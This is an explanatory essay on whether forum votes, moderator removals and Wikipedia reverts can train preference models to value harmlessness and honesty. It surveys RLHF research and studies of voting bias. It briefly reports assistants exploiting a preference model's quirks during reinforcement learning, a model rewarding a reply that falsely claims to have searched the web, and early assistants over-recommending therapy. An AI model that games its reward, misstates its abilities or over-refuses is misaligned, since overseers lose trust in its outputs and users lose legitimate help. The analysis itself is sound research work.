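# Can naturally occurring preference data teach AI systems harmlessness and honesty?

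## What natural preference data is and what it would have to teach

Natural preference data are records of choices that people made for their own reasons, such as upvoting an answer, removing a comment as a moderator, reversing a change to an encyclopedia article, or giving a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up. AI developers can use these records to train a preference model, also called a reward model, to score texts, and then train an assistant to write texts that score well. The general technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward model as a proxy objective for goals that are hard to specify directly. The quality of that proxy depends heavily on the choices used to train it.

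Suppose a user of Stack Overflow, the programming site of the Stack Exchange network, asks how to remove duplicates from a Python list without changing the order. One answer converts the list to a set, which removes the duplicates but loses the order. Another uses a dictionary, which also removes the duplicates but keeps the order. Anyone can run both to check. If the second answer gets forty upvotes and the first gets three, a model trained on those votes learns something true about which answer solves the problem.

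Suppose someone asks how to read a former partner's messages without her knowing. An assistant ought to refuse. On a forum, a moderator may well delete the question before anybody votes. If it stays up, readers who object can move on without voting, and the votes may go to a method that works or to a joke. If a working method gets twelve upvotes and a "don't do this" gets two, the record has exactly the same form as the programming one, but it marks the harmful answer as preferred.

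The programming question concerns routine quality, meaning how correctly and clearly a text does an ordinary task and whether it stays on topic. The second request involves a values-laden target, meaning a behaviour whose correctness depends on norms or on effects on other people. Votes plainly carry some information about routine quality, but it is much less clear whether they, or any other natural record, can specify a values-laden target.

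### Natural records and purpose-made labels

The usual alternative is the purpose-made label, a judgement that someone gives because a developer asked for it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected such labels. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. On the helpfulness task they picked the more helpful and honest reply. On a separate task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the other counted as better. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

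Collecting labels like these takes money and planning. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for about six weeks after both sides have agreed on instructions that cover many corner cases. Forums offer far more material. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built roughly 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange votes alone.

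Probably the most important difference between paid ratings and votes, more than price, is that voters choose their own criteria. A paid rater judges answers by the developer's criteria, but a voter doesn't record hers, and she may have liked an answer because it was correct, funny, or on her side of an argument. *Safer-Instruct* (2023) also criticizes forum votes as training signals because majority opinion heavily influences them and because people usually ask forums different things from what they ask language models.

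Purpose-made labels are also imperfect. Bai and colleagues largely let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and found that the workers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. They told the workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers still often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, which are among the easiest falsehoods to catch.

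Some data fall between the two kinds. Civility annotations add requested labels to natural text. An ordinary user wrote the comment for her own reasons, and a rater, often paid, was asked to judge whether it is toxic, rude or an attack. Visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site for comparing chatbots, bring their own questions and vote for one of two replies, but the site exists to collect such comparisons. It also matters whether the rater is the person the text was written for. A chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up gives a recipient rating, since the reply was for her. Most forum votes are bystander votes, from people who did not ask the question.

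### How a record becomes a pair

A preference model learns from preference pairs, which are two texts in the same context with one marked as better. Votes, removals and reverts are not recorded as pairs, so someone has to decide how to convert them, and those decisions affect what the model learns.

At least two published methods turn votes into preferences. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) scores each Stack Exchange answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and adds 1 if the asker accepted the answer. Answers with a negative vote count score −1. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 + 1 = 4 and a rival with 3 upvotes scores 2, so the accepted answer is treated as the better text. Two unaccepted answers with 7 and 6 upvotes both score 3 and yield no pair. Wang and colleagues subtract downvotes from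 upvotes, count acceptance as one extra upvote, and treat any difference, even a single vote, as a preference.

Even a margin of one or two votes seems to carry some signal. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on narrow and wide margins, and training on pairs one or two votes apart gave worse results on one general benchmark for preference models (about 80% against 84 to 86%) and slightly better results on another. Both recipes add the asker's acceptance to the crowd's vote total, so the recipient's rating and the bystanders' votes become one number. Most Stack Exchange posts have only one reply and can't yield a pair, so the pairs come from questions that drew competing answers with different scores.

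A removal label marks a text that a moderator has taken down, but it doesn't compare that text with another. To make a pair, a developer can match a removed comment with one that moderators left up under the same post, and mark the second as better. "Better" here means only that no moderator acted against it. Askell and colleagues instead paired Reddit comments that followed the same thread and marked the one with more upvotes as better. They first excluded deleted comments and kept only communities that they believed had the best data. This filtering makes sense if the aim is quality, but it discards the evidence most relevant to harm.

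Reverts are the easiest case because Wikipedia publishes the full edit history of every page, which contains both versions of the text. Editors often note that they are undoing "suspected vandalism". If someone changes a town's population from 12,000 to 12 million and an editor restores the old figure, the restored section counts as better than the vandalised one. Askell and colleagues made 1.4 million training pairs this way, along with 5.8 million from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit.

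### From pairs to a score, and from a score to behaviour

The standard way to turn pairs into scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give every text a hidden positive strength, and let the chance that A beats B be A's share of the two strengths added together. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, and the rule becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

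To produce r, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model to assign high probability to the recorded choices. The loss for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the option that was chosen, and training lowers the average loss.

Suppose the model scores the dictionary answer at 1.2 and the set answer at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that people prefer the dictionary answer is sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. If they do prefer it, the loss is 0.31. If they prefer the set answer, which the model gave a chance of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. The gradient on the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, so it is almost three times as large in the second case.

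The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Training on a pair therefore can't teach the model that both texts are unacceptable. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in preference data is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative shown. This hardly matters for the list of duplicates, but it matters a lot for the former partner's messages. If every answer that stayed up describes a method, the model learns which method voters liked.

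The score also reflects how often people prefer one kind of text, but not why. If people choose A over B in three out of four comparisons of a certain kind, the loss is lowest when A scores ln 3, or about 1.1 points, higher than B, whether people chose A for its accuracy or its charm.

Developers can use the preference model's score to steer an assistant in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the assistant writes N replies and the system delivers the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Training usually includes a penalty for moving the assistant too far from its starting point, although Bai and colleagues set theirs so low that they thought it might be unnecessary.

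Either way, the assistant learns to exploit whatever the preference model gets wrong. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. They then trained assistants using the first model's scores and checked the results with the second. The two models' scores agreed up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, which suggests the assistants were learning the first model's quirks. Training in this way can amplify a small error in what votes reward.

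Natural pairs don't have to supply all of a preference model's training data. In preference model pre-training, which Askell and colleagues introduced, developers first train the model on millions of natural pairs, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of purpose-made labels. Training recipes have also changed since 2021. For mathematics and code, developers now often reward answers that pass an automatic check, and keep preference scores for behaviour that no program can verify. If anything, this makes it more important to know whether votes can teach values, because votes are least needed for judging routine programming quality, where other signals are easier to obtain and more reliable.

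### Helpful, honest and harmless

In 2021, Askell and colleagues wrote that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless, though they called these criteria subtle and ambiguous. Bai and colleagues used the same wording the following year. Much of helpfulness is routine quality. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, answers concisely, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests, such as one for help building a website in assembly language.

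The criteria can conflict. Honest criticism may hurt the person who asked for it. Askell and colleagues consider conflicts between people harder, as when someone asks for help building a bomb that would harm others. A preference model that learns only about helpfulness will not resolve this by itself. Bai and colleagues found that models trained mainly on either their helpfulness or their harmlessness labels did much worse than chance on the other set. The design exaggerates the conflict because the harmlessness set consists of attempts to provoke harm, where the more obliging reply tends to be worse, though these are also the requests for which a refusal matters.

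On their account, honesty has three parts, which a natural record could capture to very different degrees. The simplest is making accurate statements. Programmers can run code and editors can check a population figure, so their votes and reverts have at least a chance of reflecting accuracy.

An assistant's confidence is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. Calibration is a property of many statements taken together, so a voter comparing two answers to one question cannot see it. She can notice a confident tone, though, and may well reward it.

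An honest assistant must also be truthful about its own abilities, its knowledge and, as far as it has access to them, its internal states. Askell and colleagues did not want an assistant that imitates what a humble expert would say, or implies that it can book a flight when it cannot. Forum text is awkward material for teaching this. "I've run this on my own server for ten years" may be true of the person who posted it, but it is false of any assistant that learns to write it, and upvotes on the original post don't mark the difference.

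Bai and colleagues found a case that combines these failures in a preference model trained on both natural pairs and purpose-made labels. They wrote two replies by hand to a question about American presidential elections. One admitted not knowing the answer, and the other claimed to have done a Google search and then got the number of electors wrong. The model scored the second much higher. The handwritten replies probably differed from the machine-written ones in the crowdworkers' comparisons, which may explain part of the error.

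Harmlessness also has three parts. The first is inoffensive language, free of insult and discrimination. This part is closest to what moderators and civility raters already judge, and much of it is visible in the text itself. The second is refusing dangerous requests. A courteous, well-organised recipe for a poison would pass any test of civility, but it is wrong because of the request it answers and what the reader might do next. The third is recognising requests that disguise their purpose without over-refusing, which means turning down requests that only look harmful.

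The remaining part is care with sensitive or consequential advice. Someone who asks whether she can stop taking her blood-pressure tablets because she feels fine needs an answer that reflects how little a stranger can know about her health. A warm "I did, and I've never felt better" might get many votes, and the voters would never learn what happened to her. Too much caution is also a failure. Early assistants in the work of Bai and colleagues recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Askell and colleagues add that what counts as harmful, and how harmful it is, varies with culture, the person asking, and the time and place. A forum's votes reflect one community's judgments about harm.

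## Arguments about when votes and edits can define a target

### The case for natural data

People who favour natural preference data usually start by arguing that it is plentiful. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) argue that purpose-made labels cost too much to scale, while chatbot users give feedback without being asked. They read a standard collection of conversations and found explicit feedback in up to about 30% of them. They then used an automatic method to extract hundreds of thousands of pieces of feedback from over a million conversations.

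Voters and editors also have a stake in the outcome. Someone who asks how to remove duplicates from a list has a program to finish, and she will soon find out if the answer she accepts doesn't work. A paid rater comparing two answers to the same question loses little by guessing.

The last attraction is that nobody told the voters what to value. When raters follow written instructions, the opinions and blind spots of whoever wrote them affect every label, which is partly why Wang and colleagues would rather train on choices people make anyway. The philosopher Iason Gabriel is mostly a critic of this idea, but in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) he grants that AI systems can get data on revealed preferences, meaning preferences inferred from what people do. He adds that these preferences could help a system avoid doing things that no one wants.

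This case doesn't depend on voters being careful. If their mistakes are random, enough votes will still show which answer people prefer.

### Noise and bias

Suppose 90% of readers prefer answer A to answer B, but 20% of votes flip at random because people misread or click the wrong arrow. A then gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of all votes from readers who prefer it and 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% by mistake from readers who prefer B, for a total of 74%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a vote share of p corresponds to a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). The flipped votes therefore reduce the gap from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below one half.

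Research on noisy labels often assumes this kind of error. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a training method for noisy preferences, says the standard assumption is that every label has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the two texts contain. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes simulations that reverse up to 40% of labels in this way. When features are normally distributed, such errors bias the scale of what standard training learns but not its direction, much as the gap above shrank without changing sign.

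Training experiments also suggest that if votes teach harmlessness badly, careless voters are probably not the main reason. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the scaling trend found with clean labels persisted with a slightly looser fit. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model's average score on a common benchmark fell from 80.4% to 75.7% when the share of training labels replaced with random ones rose from a quarter to a half. Its score on the benchmark's safety questions fell only from 88.5% to 87.8%.

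Bias is different, because more votes make a biased estimate more precise without correcting the bias. Suppose most visitors to the thread about reading a former partner's messages came for a method, and 80% of them prefer an answer that supplies one to an answer that objects. The score gap is ln 4, or 1.39, in the wrong direction, even though every vote correctly reports its voter's opinion. With 100 votes, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.90 to 1.88. With 10,000 votes, it runs from 1.34 to 1.44.

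In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng considers election surveys in which about 2.3 million Americans reported whether they would vote for Donald Trump. He calculates that their answers were only as accurate as those of a random sample of about 400 people, because willingness to answer was very slightly related to voting preference.

The size of Stack Exchange doesn't by itself answer the objections to natural data, because each objection gives a reason to expect errors in one direction.

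### Voters' norms and an assistant's norms

The simplest reason is that voters apply the norms of the forum where they vote. Voters on a joke forum rightly favor the funniest reply, but a model trained on those votes may learn to joke about an overdose.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a rater who picks the less harmful of two replies is judging how good each one is as an example of a certain kind of thing, here a harmless reply, rather than saying which she would like to receive. Many forum votes are similar judgements, since an upvote on Stack Overflow often means "good answer for this site". But what makes a good answer for a site differs from what makes a good reply from an assistant, most of all where harm is concerned.

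Even a direct question can elicit the wrong judgement. In one of their examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The developer learns something about what users enjoy, but very little about whether the model ought to generate such stories. They also warn that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their pooled labels will almost certainly cause harm. That warning applies to paid raters as well as voters.

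They argue more broadly that preferences shouldn't be the target of training at all. People construct preferences from values and reasons, and revise them as they learn or as their circumstances change. Instead, an assistant should meet standards that suit its role, and the people affected should negotiate those standards. On this view, a good assistant might talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and might refuse to help with it even if asked directly.

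Gabriel reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about one person and one AI system. People want things that harm them, for example through ignorance or addiction. They also want to control other people's private lives, and sometimes want to see others suffer. And people who have had few opportunities may come to want little, so a system that gives them what they choose would keep them deprived. These cases reflect the distinction between facts and values. A record of what people chose can't establish what they ought to have chosen, because they could all have been mistaken.

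One reply is to count only informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they were rational and knew the facts. This works well for some cases. A reader who upvoted "I stopped my blood-pressure tablets and never felt better" would presumably withdraw her vote if she learned that high blood pressure often has no symptoms. But Gabriel points out that someone has to construct this filter, so the developer is no longer just inferring values from behaviour. Information also doesn't remove malice, since the man who wants to read his former partner's messages may fully understand what he is doing.

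Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves give the better reply, which is that preferences can be evidence about a norm without being what the assistant should satisfy. They also accept a single numerical score in narrow settings where people readily trade one value against another, such as maths homework. Programming answers seem to fit that description. This reply lets developers keep using votes as data, but a developer who treats votes as evidence of a norm needs a separate account of the norm to check them against, and so gives up part of the freedom from instructions that made votes attractive.

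### People who cast no vote

The former partner doesn't know the thread exists, so her objection isn't in the record. The reader who stopped taking her tablets may have voted while she still felt fine, and may be unable to come back and change her vote. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the wellbeing of others. A vote total counts only the people who voted, so it can leave out both users and others who are affected.

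This objection mostly doesn't apply to routine quality. When a sorting function fails, the person harmed is usually the one who asked for it, and she can vote. Value-laden targets largely concern effects on other people, so the votes that matter most tend to be missing.

However, voters can care about people who aren't there. A bystander may downvote the spying method because she imagines being its victim. Gabriel similarly argues that the preferences of living people can protect future generations if the living care about them, though he expects that concern to weaken for people further in the future. Some voters surely do care about absent people, but their votes protect only the victims they can picture and sympathise with.

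Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators from the people a harm would affect most directly, partly because those people tend to know more about it. A developer who commissions labels can do that. A developer who uses a forum's existing votes can give some voters more weight than others, but cannot add the view of the former partner, who did not vote.

Affected people who do vote may still be outnumbered. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the information a small nuisance, losing 1 unit of benefit each, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. If the chatbot shows the information, users gain an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 ×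 1 = 3.2 units. But they vote four to one against seeing it, so the score gap is again 1.39 in the wrong direction.

A single vote doesn't show how much the voter cares. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that many noisy comparisons from one person would show this, because people choose more consistently when their preferences are stronger. But when each anonymous user supplies as little as one comparison, there is no way to sort users into groups and estimate what each group wants.

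### What a model learns from pooled aims

The Pell Grant case is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the preference model's input. Examples include a voter's income, her mood, and whether she was voting for accuracy or humor. They prove that, given unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons between all options, standard training ranks the options by Borda count, which is the average probability that people choose an option over the alternatives.

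This can place a majority's favourite below another reply. Suppose a refusal, a working method and a joke appear as replies in many similar threads, and the model can't tell which community voted in each. In 60% of the threads, the community ranks the refusal first, the method second and the joke last. In the other 40%, it ranks the method first, then the joke, then the refusal.

| Reply | Wins against refusal | Wins against method | Wins against joke | Average |
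|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Method | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Joke | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The refusal beats each of the other replies in most threads, but the reply giving the method gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the joke. Without the joke, the refusal wins 60% to 40%. With the joke, the refusal comes first only if it is the preferred reply in more than two thirds of the threads. On a forum, the set of replies depends on who happened to post.

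Pooling isn't always this damaging. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned ranking generally matches average benefit if hidden differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every option. Without that condition, the match isn't guaranteed, and no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Borda count tends to give too little weight to very strong preferences, which hurts the low-income students but would be welcome if the strong preferences belonged to fanatics.

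They tested the idea on the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each test pair contained a safe reply and a harmful reply to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick an assistant into misbehaving. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs. A model trained only on harmlessness did so in 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at judging ordinary helpfulness. The model trained on both sets scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of pairs.

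Their remedy is to have the model predict a range of scores for each reply, so that the range is wide when hidden aims disagree. Judging replies by the bottom 1% of that range reduced the figure to 13.4% in the better of two versions, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. The labels were purpose-made and had two known aims, whereas forum votes may mix dozens that no one has listed. The test also measured a preference model's scores rather than an assistant's behaviour.

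The theorem also weakens the claim that natural data are free of a developer's influence. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every training objective of this kind implicitly sets a rule for collective decisions. Even if a developer writes no instructions for voters, she still chooses how to combine their votes.

### Behaviour that misreports what people want

Many platforms rank posts by likes, comments and time spent, so an answer that holds attention is shown to more people and has more chances to collect votes. How much this distorts scores has to be measured, but there is also a theoretical argument that users' behaviour can mislead a platform that is trying to serve them.

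Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, when she was hoping he would take it away. With salad, refilling would have been fine. In their model each user has an impulsive side, which grabs the next item if it appeals, and a reflective side, whose view counts as what she really wants. Four quantities matter: the average value v of an item while she still wants more, the value W of spending that time elsewhere, the chance q that her reflective side wants to continue after an item, and the chance p that an item hooks her impulsive side. If she visits at all, then on average

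session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

With v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and no impulsive pull (p = 0), she views 5 items and gains 5 units. The platform then changes its content, and sessions lengthen to 6 items. If the new content holds her considered interest for longer (q = 5/6), her benefit rises to 6. If it only strengthens the impulsive pull (p = 0.5), her benefit falls to 4. The platform sees 6 items in both cases. If it keeps raising p, her benefit reaches zero when sessions reach 10 items, and beyond that point she stops visiting.

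The best reply comes from Kleinberg and colleagues themselves. In their basic model, longer sessions do mean happier users when impulse plays no part, and content that appeals to impulse can also be valuable. Voting also differs from scrolling. Someone who runs a piece of code and then returns to upvote it has probably thought about it, so her vote is closer to a considered choice, while an upvote on a cruel joke halfway down a feed may be closer to an impulse. The model shows that behaviour alone can't distinguish the two, but it doesn't estimate how often votes are impulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even small amounts of additional data could help platforms learn more about their content.

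### The answer nobody posted

Votes can only rank texts that someone wrote, so they can't favour a refusal in a thread where nobody posted one. Gabriel raises the general problem that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices people face. Emergencies, for example, are rare in the data but may matter a great deal morally. How rare refusals are in human writing is a separate, empirical question.

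The natural reply is that a preference model can score any text, including kinds it wasn't trained on. It might learn that caution deserves a high score from medical threads where voters favour "ask your doctor before you stop", and then score a refusal highly in another setting. It will have to extrapolate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, drawing on work by Dai and Fleisig, points out that a language model can produce a vast range of outputs, whereas an election has a fixed list of candidates.

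But extrapolation could just as easily go the other way. In thread after thread on a programming site, a reply that declines to answer presumably gets fewer votes than one that solves the problem. A model could correctly learn from this that declining is bad for questions about Python lists, then wrongly apply the lesson to questions about poisons. Edits are less prone to this problem because a Wikipedia editor who dislikes both existing versions can write a third.

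### The size of each bias

If 80% of visitors approve of the harmful answer and all the absent voters would reject it, the majority verdict changes only when the absent voters make up more than 37.5% of everyone who should count. If they make up 20%, approval is still 64%. Argument can establish that voters are absent, but somebody has to find out how many there are and how they would have voted.

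Counting everyone equally is itself a moral choice. Gabriel describes rights as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that can't easily be added up. If the former partner has a right to keep the messages private, votes couldn't overrule that right, however many readers wanted to see them. Votes might still show whether a community recognises the right.

Argument alone also can't establish whether the biases add up or cancel out. A lurid answer might benefit from the attention it attracts but lose votes because it violates the site's norms. A few hundred terrible threads might barely affect a preference model trained on millions of ordinary ones, or reinforcement learning might produce exactly the behaviour that the model learned to reward from those few hundred.

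Measuring any of this requires a standard that is independent of the votes. For programming answers, a researcher can run the code. For harm, she usually has to compare the votes with other people's judgements. Those judgements are unreliable too, as disagreements between crowdworkers and company researchers in Bai and colleagues' study showed, so some of any gap she finds will come from errors in the judgements.

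## Studies of what online votes reward

On most sites people see the current score before they vote, so one vote can influence the next. In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this with a randomised experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments a false upvote, gave others a false downvote and left the rest alone. MIT News reports that a false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment than if it had been left alone, and raised its final rating by 25% on average.

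The random assignment matters because a comment with many upvotes may simply be good. Unlike false upvotes, false downvotes had little net effect, because they attracted both more downvotes and roughly offsetting upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the false votes drew more people into voting but apparently didn't change what kind of people voted. The share of upvotes changed within the same groups of users, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion.

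A 25% rise can change what a preference model learns. Suppose two comments would have ended with 40 and 45 upvotes, but a false upvote raises the first to 50. The method of Wang and colleagues treats any difference as a preference, so it labels the first comment as better instead of the second. The method of Askell and colleagues gives both comments a rounded score of 6, so it drops the pair.

Muchnik and colleagues picked comments at random, so the votes they added favoured no particular kind of text. Herding after such votes only adds noise to the scores, but later votes don't average it out because they follow the early ones. On a real forum, the early voters aren't a random sample of readers. If the people who read new posts enjoy cruelty more than later readers do, their taste can persist in the final score.

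Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit, with random votes on about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments. Four days later, a random upvote had raised a post's score by 11% on average and a random downvote had lowered it by 5%. For comments, upvotes had no clear effect and downvotes cut the final score by 37%, so Reddit's users didn't correct the random downvotes as the users in 2013 had. One likely reason is that Reddit sorts comments by score, while the 2013 site sorted them by time, so a downvote on Reddit also moves a comment down the page, where fewer people see it. A few hugely popular posts and comments dominate Reddit's averages, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the sample sizes suggest.

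The 2013 experiment found herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT, general news or "fun". It wasn't designed to explain the difference, and it doesn't show that voters follow each other more where values are at stake. What counts as fun is surely as subjective as anything in business news, yet the experiment found no herding on "fun" stories.

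### Who saw which comment

Exposure bias occurs when a text's score is distorted by how many people saw it and when. If a comment posted at 9 a.m. has 60 points and one posted at noon has 40, readers may have preferred the first, or it may have scored higher because it had three more hours to collect votes. If the noon comment has 60 points and the earlier one has 40, the extra time can't explain the difference.

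Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford used this reasoning to build the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 communities, on subjects from baking to law. They meant to keep a pair only if the later comment had the higher score, but their published description is inconsistent. The description of the timestamp field matches their intent, while one selection rule reverses it by requiring the preferred comment to be no later than the other comment. *Data Checklist* (2024) repeats the reversed rule. Anyone using the data should check the timestamps, since the reversed rule would keep exactly the pairs in which a head start could explain the higher score.

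Comparing posting times removes the head start but not other differences in exposure. A late comment that gets two quick upvotes moves up the page and gains readers, and Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default. The Stanford researchers also acknowledge herding, warning that people who voted without seeing the scores might not have produced the same preferences.

The dataset has a more basic limit for teaching harmlessness, because it includes only comments with more upvotes than downvotes and so has no examples of what readers rejected overall. The researchers also left out adult posts and comments by moderators, and they chose communities that were well moderated and valued helpfulness. They say the data are not meant for reducing harm and recommend Anthropic's harmlessness labels instead. Even so, about 30,500 of the pairs, or 8%, come from forums for medical and legal questions,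 where a popular answer can do serious damage. A model trained on those pairs learns which comment readers preferred, though both may give bad advice.

The preferred comment is also not necessarily the more accurate one. The researchers name r/AskHistorians as an exception because its moderators expect answers to cite sources, but that subreddit supplies less than 1% of the pairs. If higher-voted answers there are more accurate, that is probably largely because moderators decide which answers readers can vote on.

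The votes contain a pattern that a model can learn. A model trained on all 18 communities predicts the preferred comment in 72 to 73% of test pairs, and in 65 to 80% within single communities. Part of the pattern is length, but *Data Checklist* finds that pairs of equally long comments still carry usable information. The pattern also seems to transfer poorly to other settings. The Stanford researchers expect a model trained on cooking questions to do poorly on questions about cars. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), every family of models trained on this dataset scored below its untrained baseline on a test of assistant replies.

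### Code that works and code that is safe

Votes ought to be most reliable in programming, since anyone can run the code, but security flaws are harder to see than errors. For example, an app that connects to a server should check the server's certificate, which is evidence that the server is genuine. When that check fails during development, a programmer may ask how to get rid of the error. An answer that makes the app trust every certificate removes the error immediately but lets an attacker impersonate the server. The programmer who upvotes this answer has tested it and seen that it works, but it endangers her app's users, who will probably never see the thread.

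Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, compared the scores of secure and insecure answers on Stack Overflow. They collected Java code from the site that used security functions, kept snippets that appeared more than once in similar form, and labelled them by hand against a list of known weaknesses. They classed 785 answers as secure and 644 as insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones.

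Exposure explains part of this gap. Threads with insecure answers averaged 36,508 views, against 18,713 for threads with secure ones. Dividing average scores by average views gives about 3.8 points per 10,000 views for insecure answers and 2.7 for secure ones. Per view, insecure answers therefore still score about 1.4 times as high as secure ones, down from nearly three times before the adjustment.

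The asker's acceptance was no better as a guide. Of the 536 accepted answers they examined, 239 (45%) were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. Expertise helped only a little, if at all, as 26 of 72 answers (36%) from highly reputed "trusted users" were insecure. Among all answers about encrypted connections, the topic of the certificate example, 70% were insecure.

These figures don't translate directly into preference pairs, because a pair compares two answers to one question and the averages run across many questions. Insecure answers may have scored well partly because they were posted under popular questions. Older answers have also had longer to gather votes, and some probably used methods that most programmers still considered acceptable at the time. The sample covers only repeated Java code. The study gives good reason to distrust votes as a measure of security, but it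 doesn't show how often they would mislead a preference model.

Programmers do use code from Stack Overflow answers. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) examined 1.3 million Android apps and found security-related code from the site in 15.4% of them. Of those apps, 97.9% contained at least one insecure snippet. The study measured copying rather than voting, so it doesn't show whether programmers chose the insecure code because of its score.

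Even correctness can be only weakly linked to approval. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which answers askers accept on Math Stack Exchange. Their score was the chance of ranking a random accepted answer above a random unaccepted one, so guessing scores 0.50. Programs that checked features such as whether formulas were correct scored at most 0.55. A language model applying written criteria, such as whether every step of the argument followed, scored about 0.65. Programs can verify only some of what makes an informal proof right, so their low score may reflect weak checks more than careless askers. Still, askers seem to have rewarded clear and convincing arguments more than anything a program could confirm.

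### Truth, anger and hostility

Stack Overflow asks its voters to judge usefulness, but people on social media share and like things for many reasons. Several large studies have measured what they reward against outside standards.

The best-known study of truth and online sharing is *The Spread of True and False News Online*, which Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published in 2018. They traced about 126,000 chains of tweets spreading stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and they spread faster and further. This seems to be partly because the false stories were less like what users had recently seen. But fact-checkers mostly choose stories that are already in dispute, and some people retweet a story to mock it. The study is good evidence that contested news isn't shared more when it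 is true, but much weaker evidence about how people vote on answers to ordinary questions.

Approval can also change how people write. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People who got more likes and retweets than usual for an outraged tweet tended to express more outrage afterwards. Other things in users' lives could produce that pattern, but two behavioural experiments had similar results. Reinforcement learning from votes would train an assistant in a similar way, with far more repetitions.

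People may engage with outrage without wanting it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for several hundred users with the most recent tweets from accounts those users followed. They found that 62% of the political tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, against 52% of those in the chronological feed, and that 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, against 38%. Yet users did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets. When the researchers re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, anger fell, though one version of this ranking also favoured tweets from the user's own political side.

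Milli's measurements of real users show the gap that Kleinberg and colleagues predicted between impulse and considered choice. But engagement includes clicks and replies, even furious replies from people who hated the tweet. An upvote is more deliberate, so Milli's result may not apply to votes.

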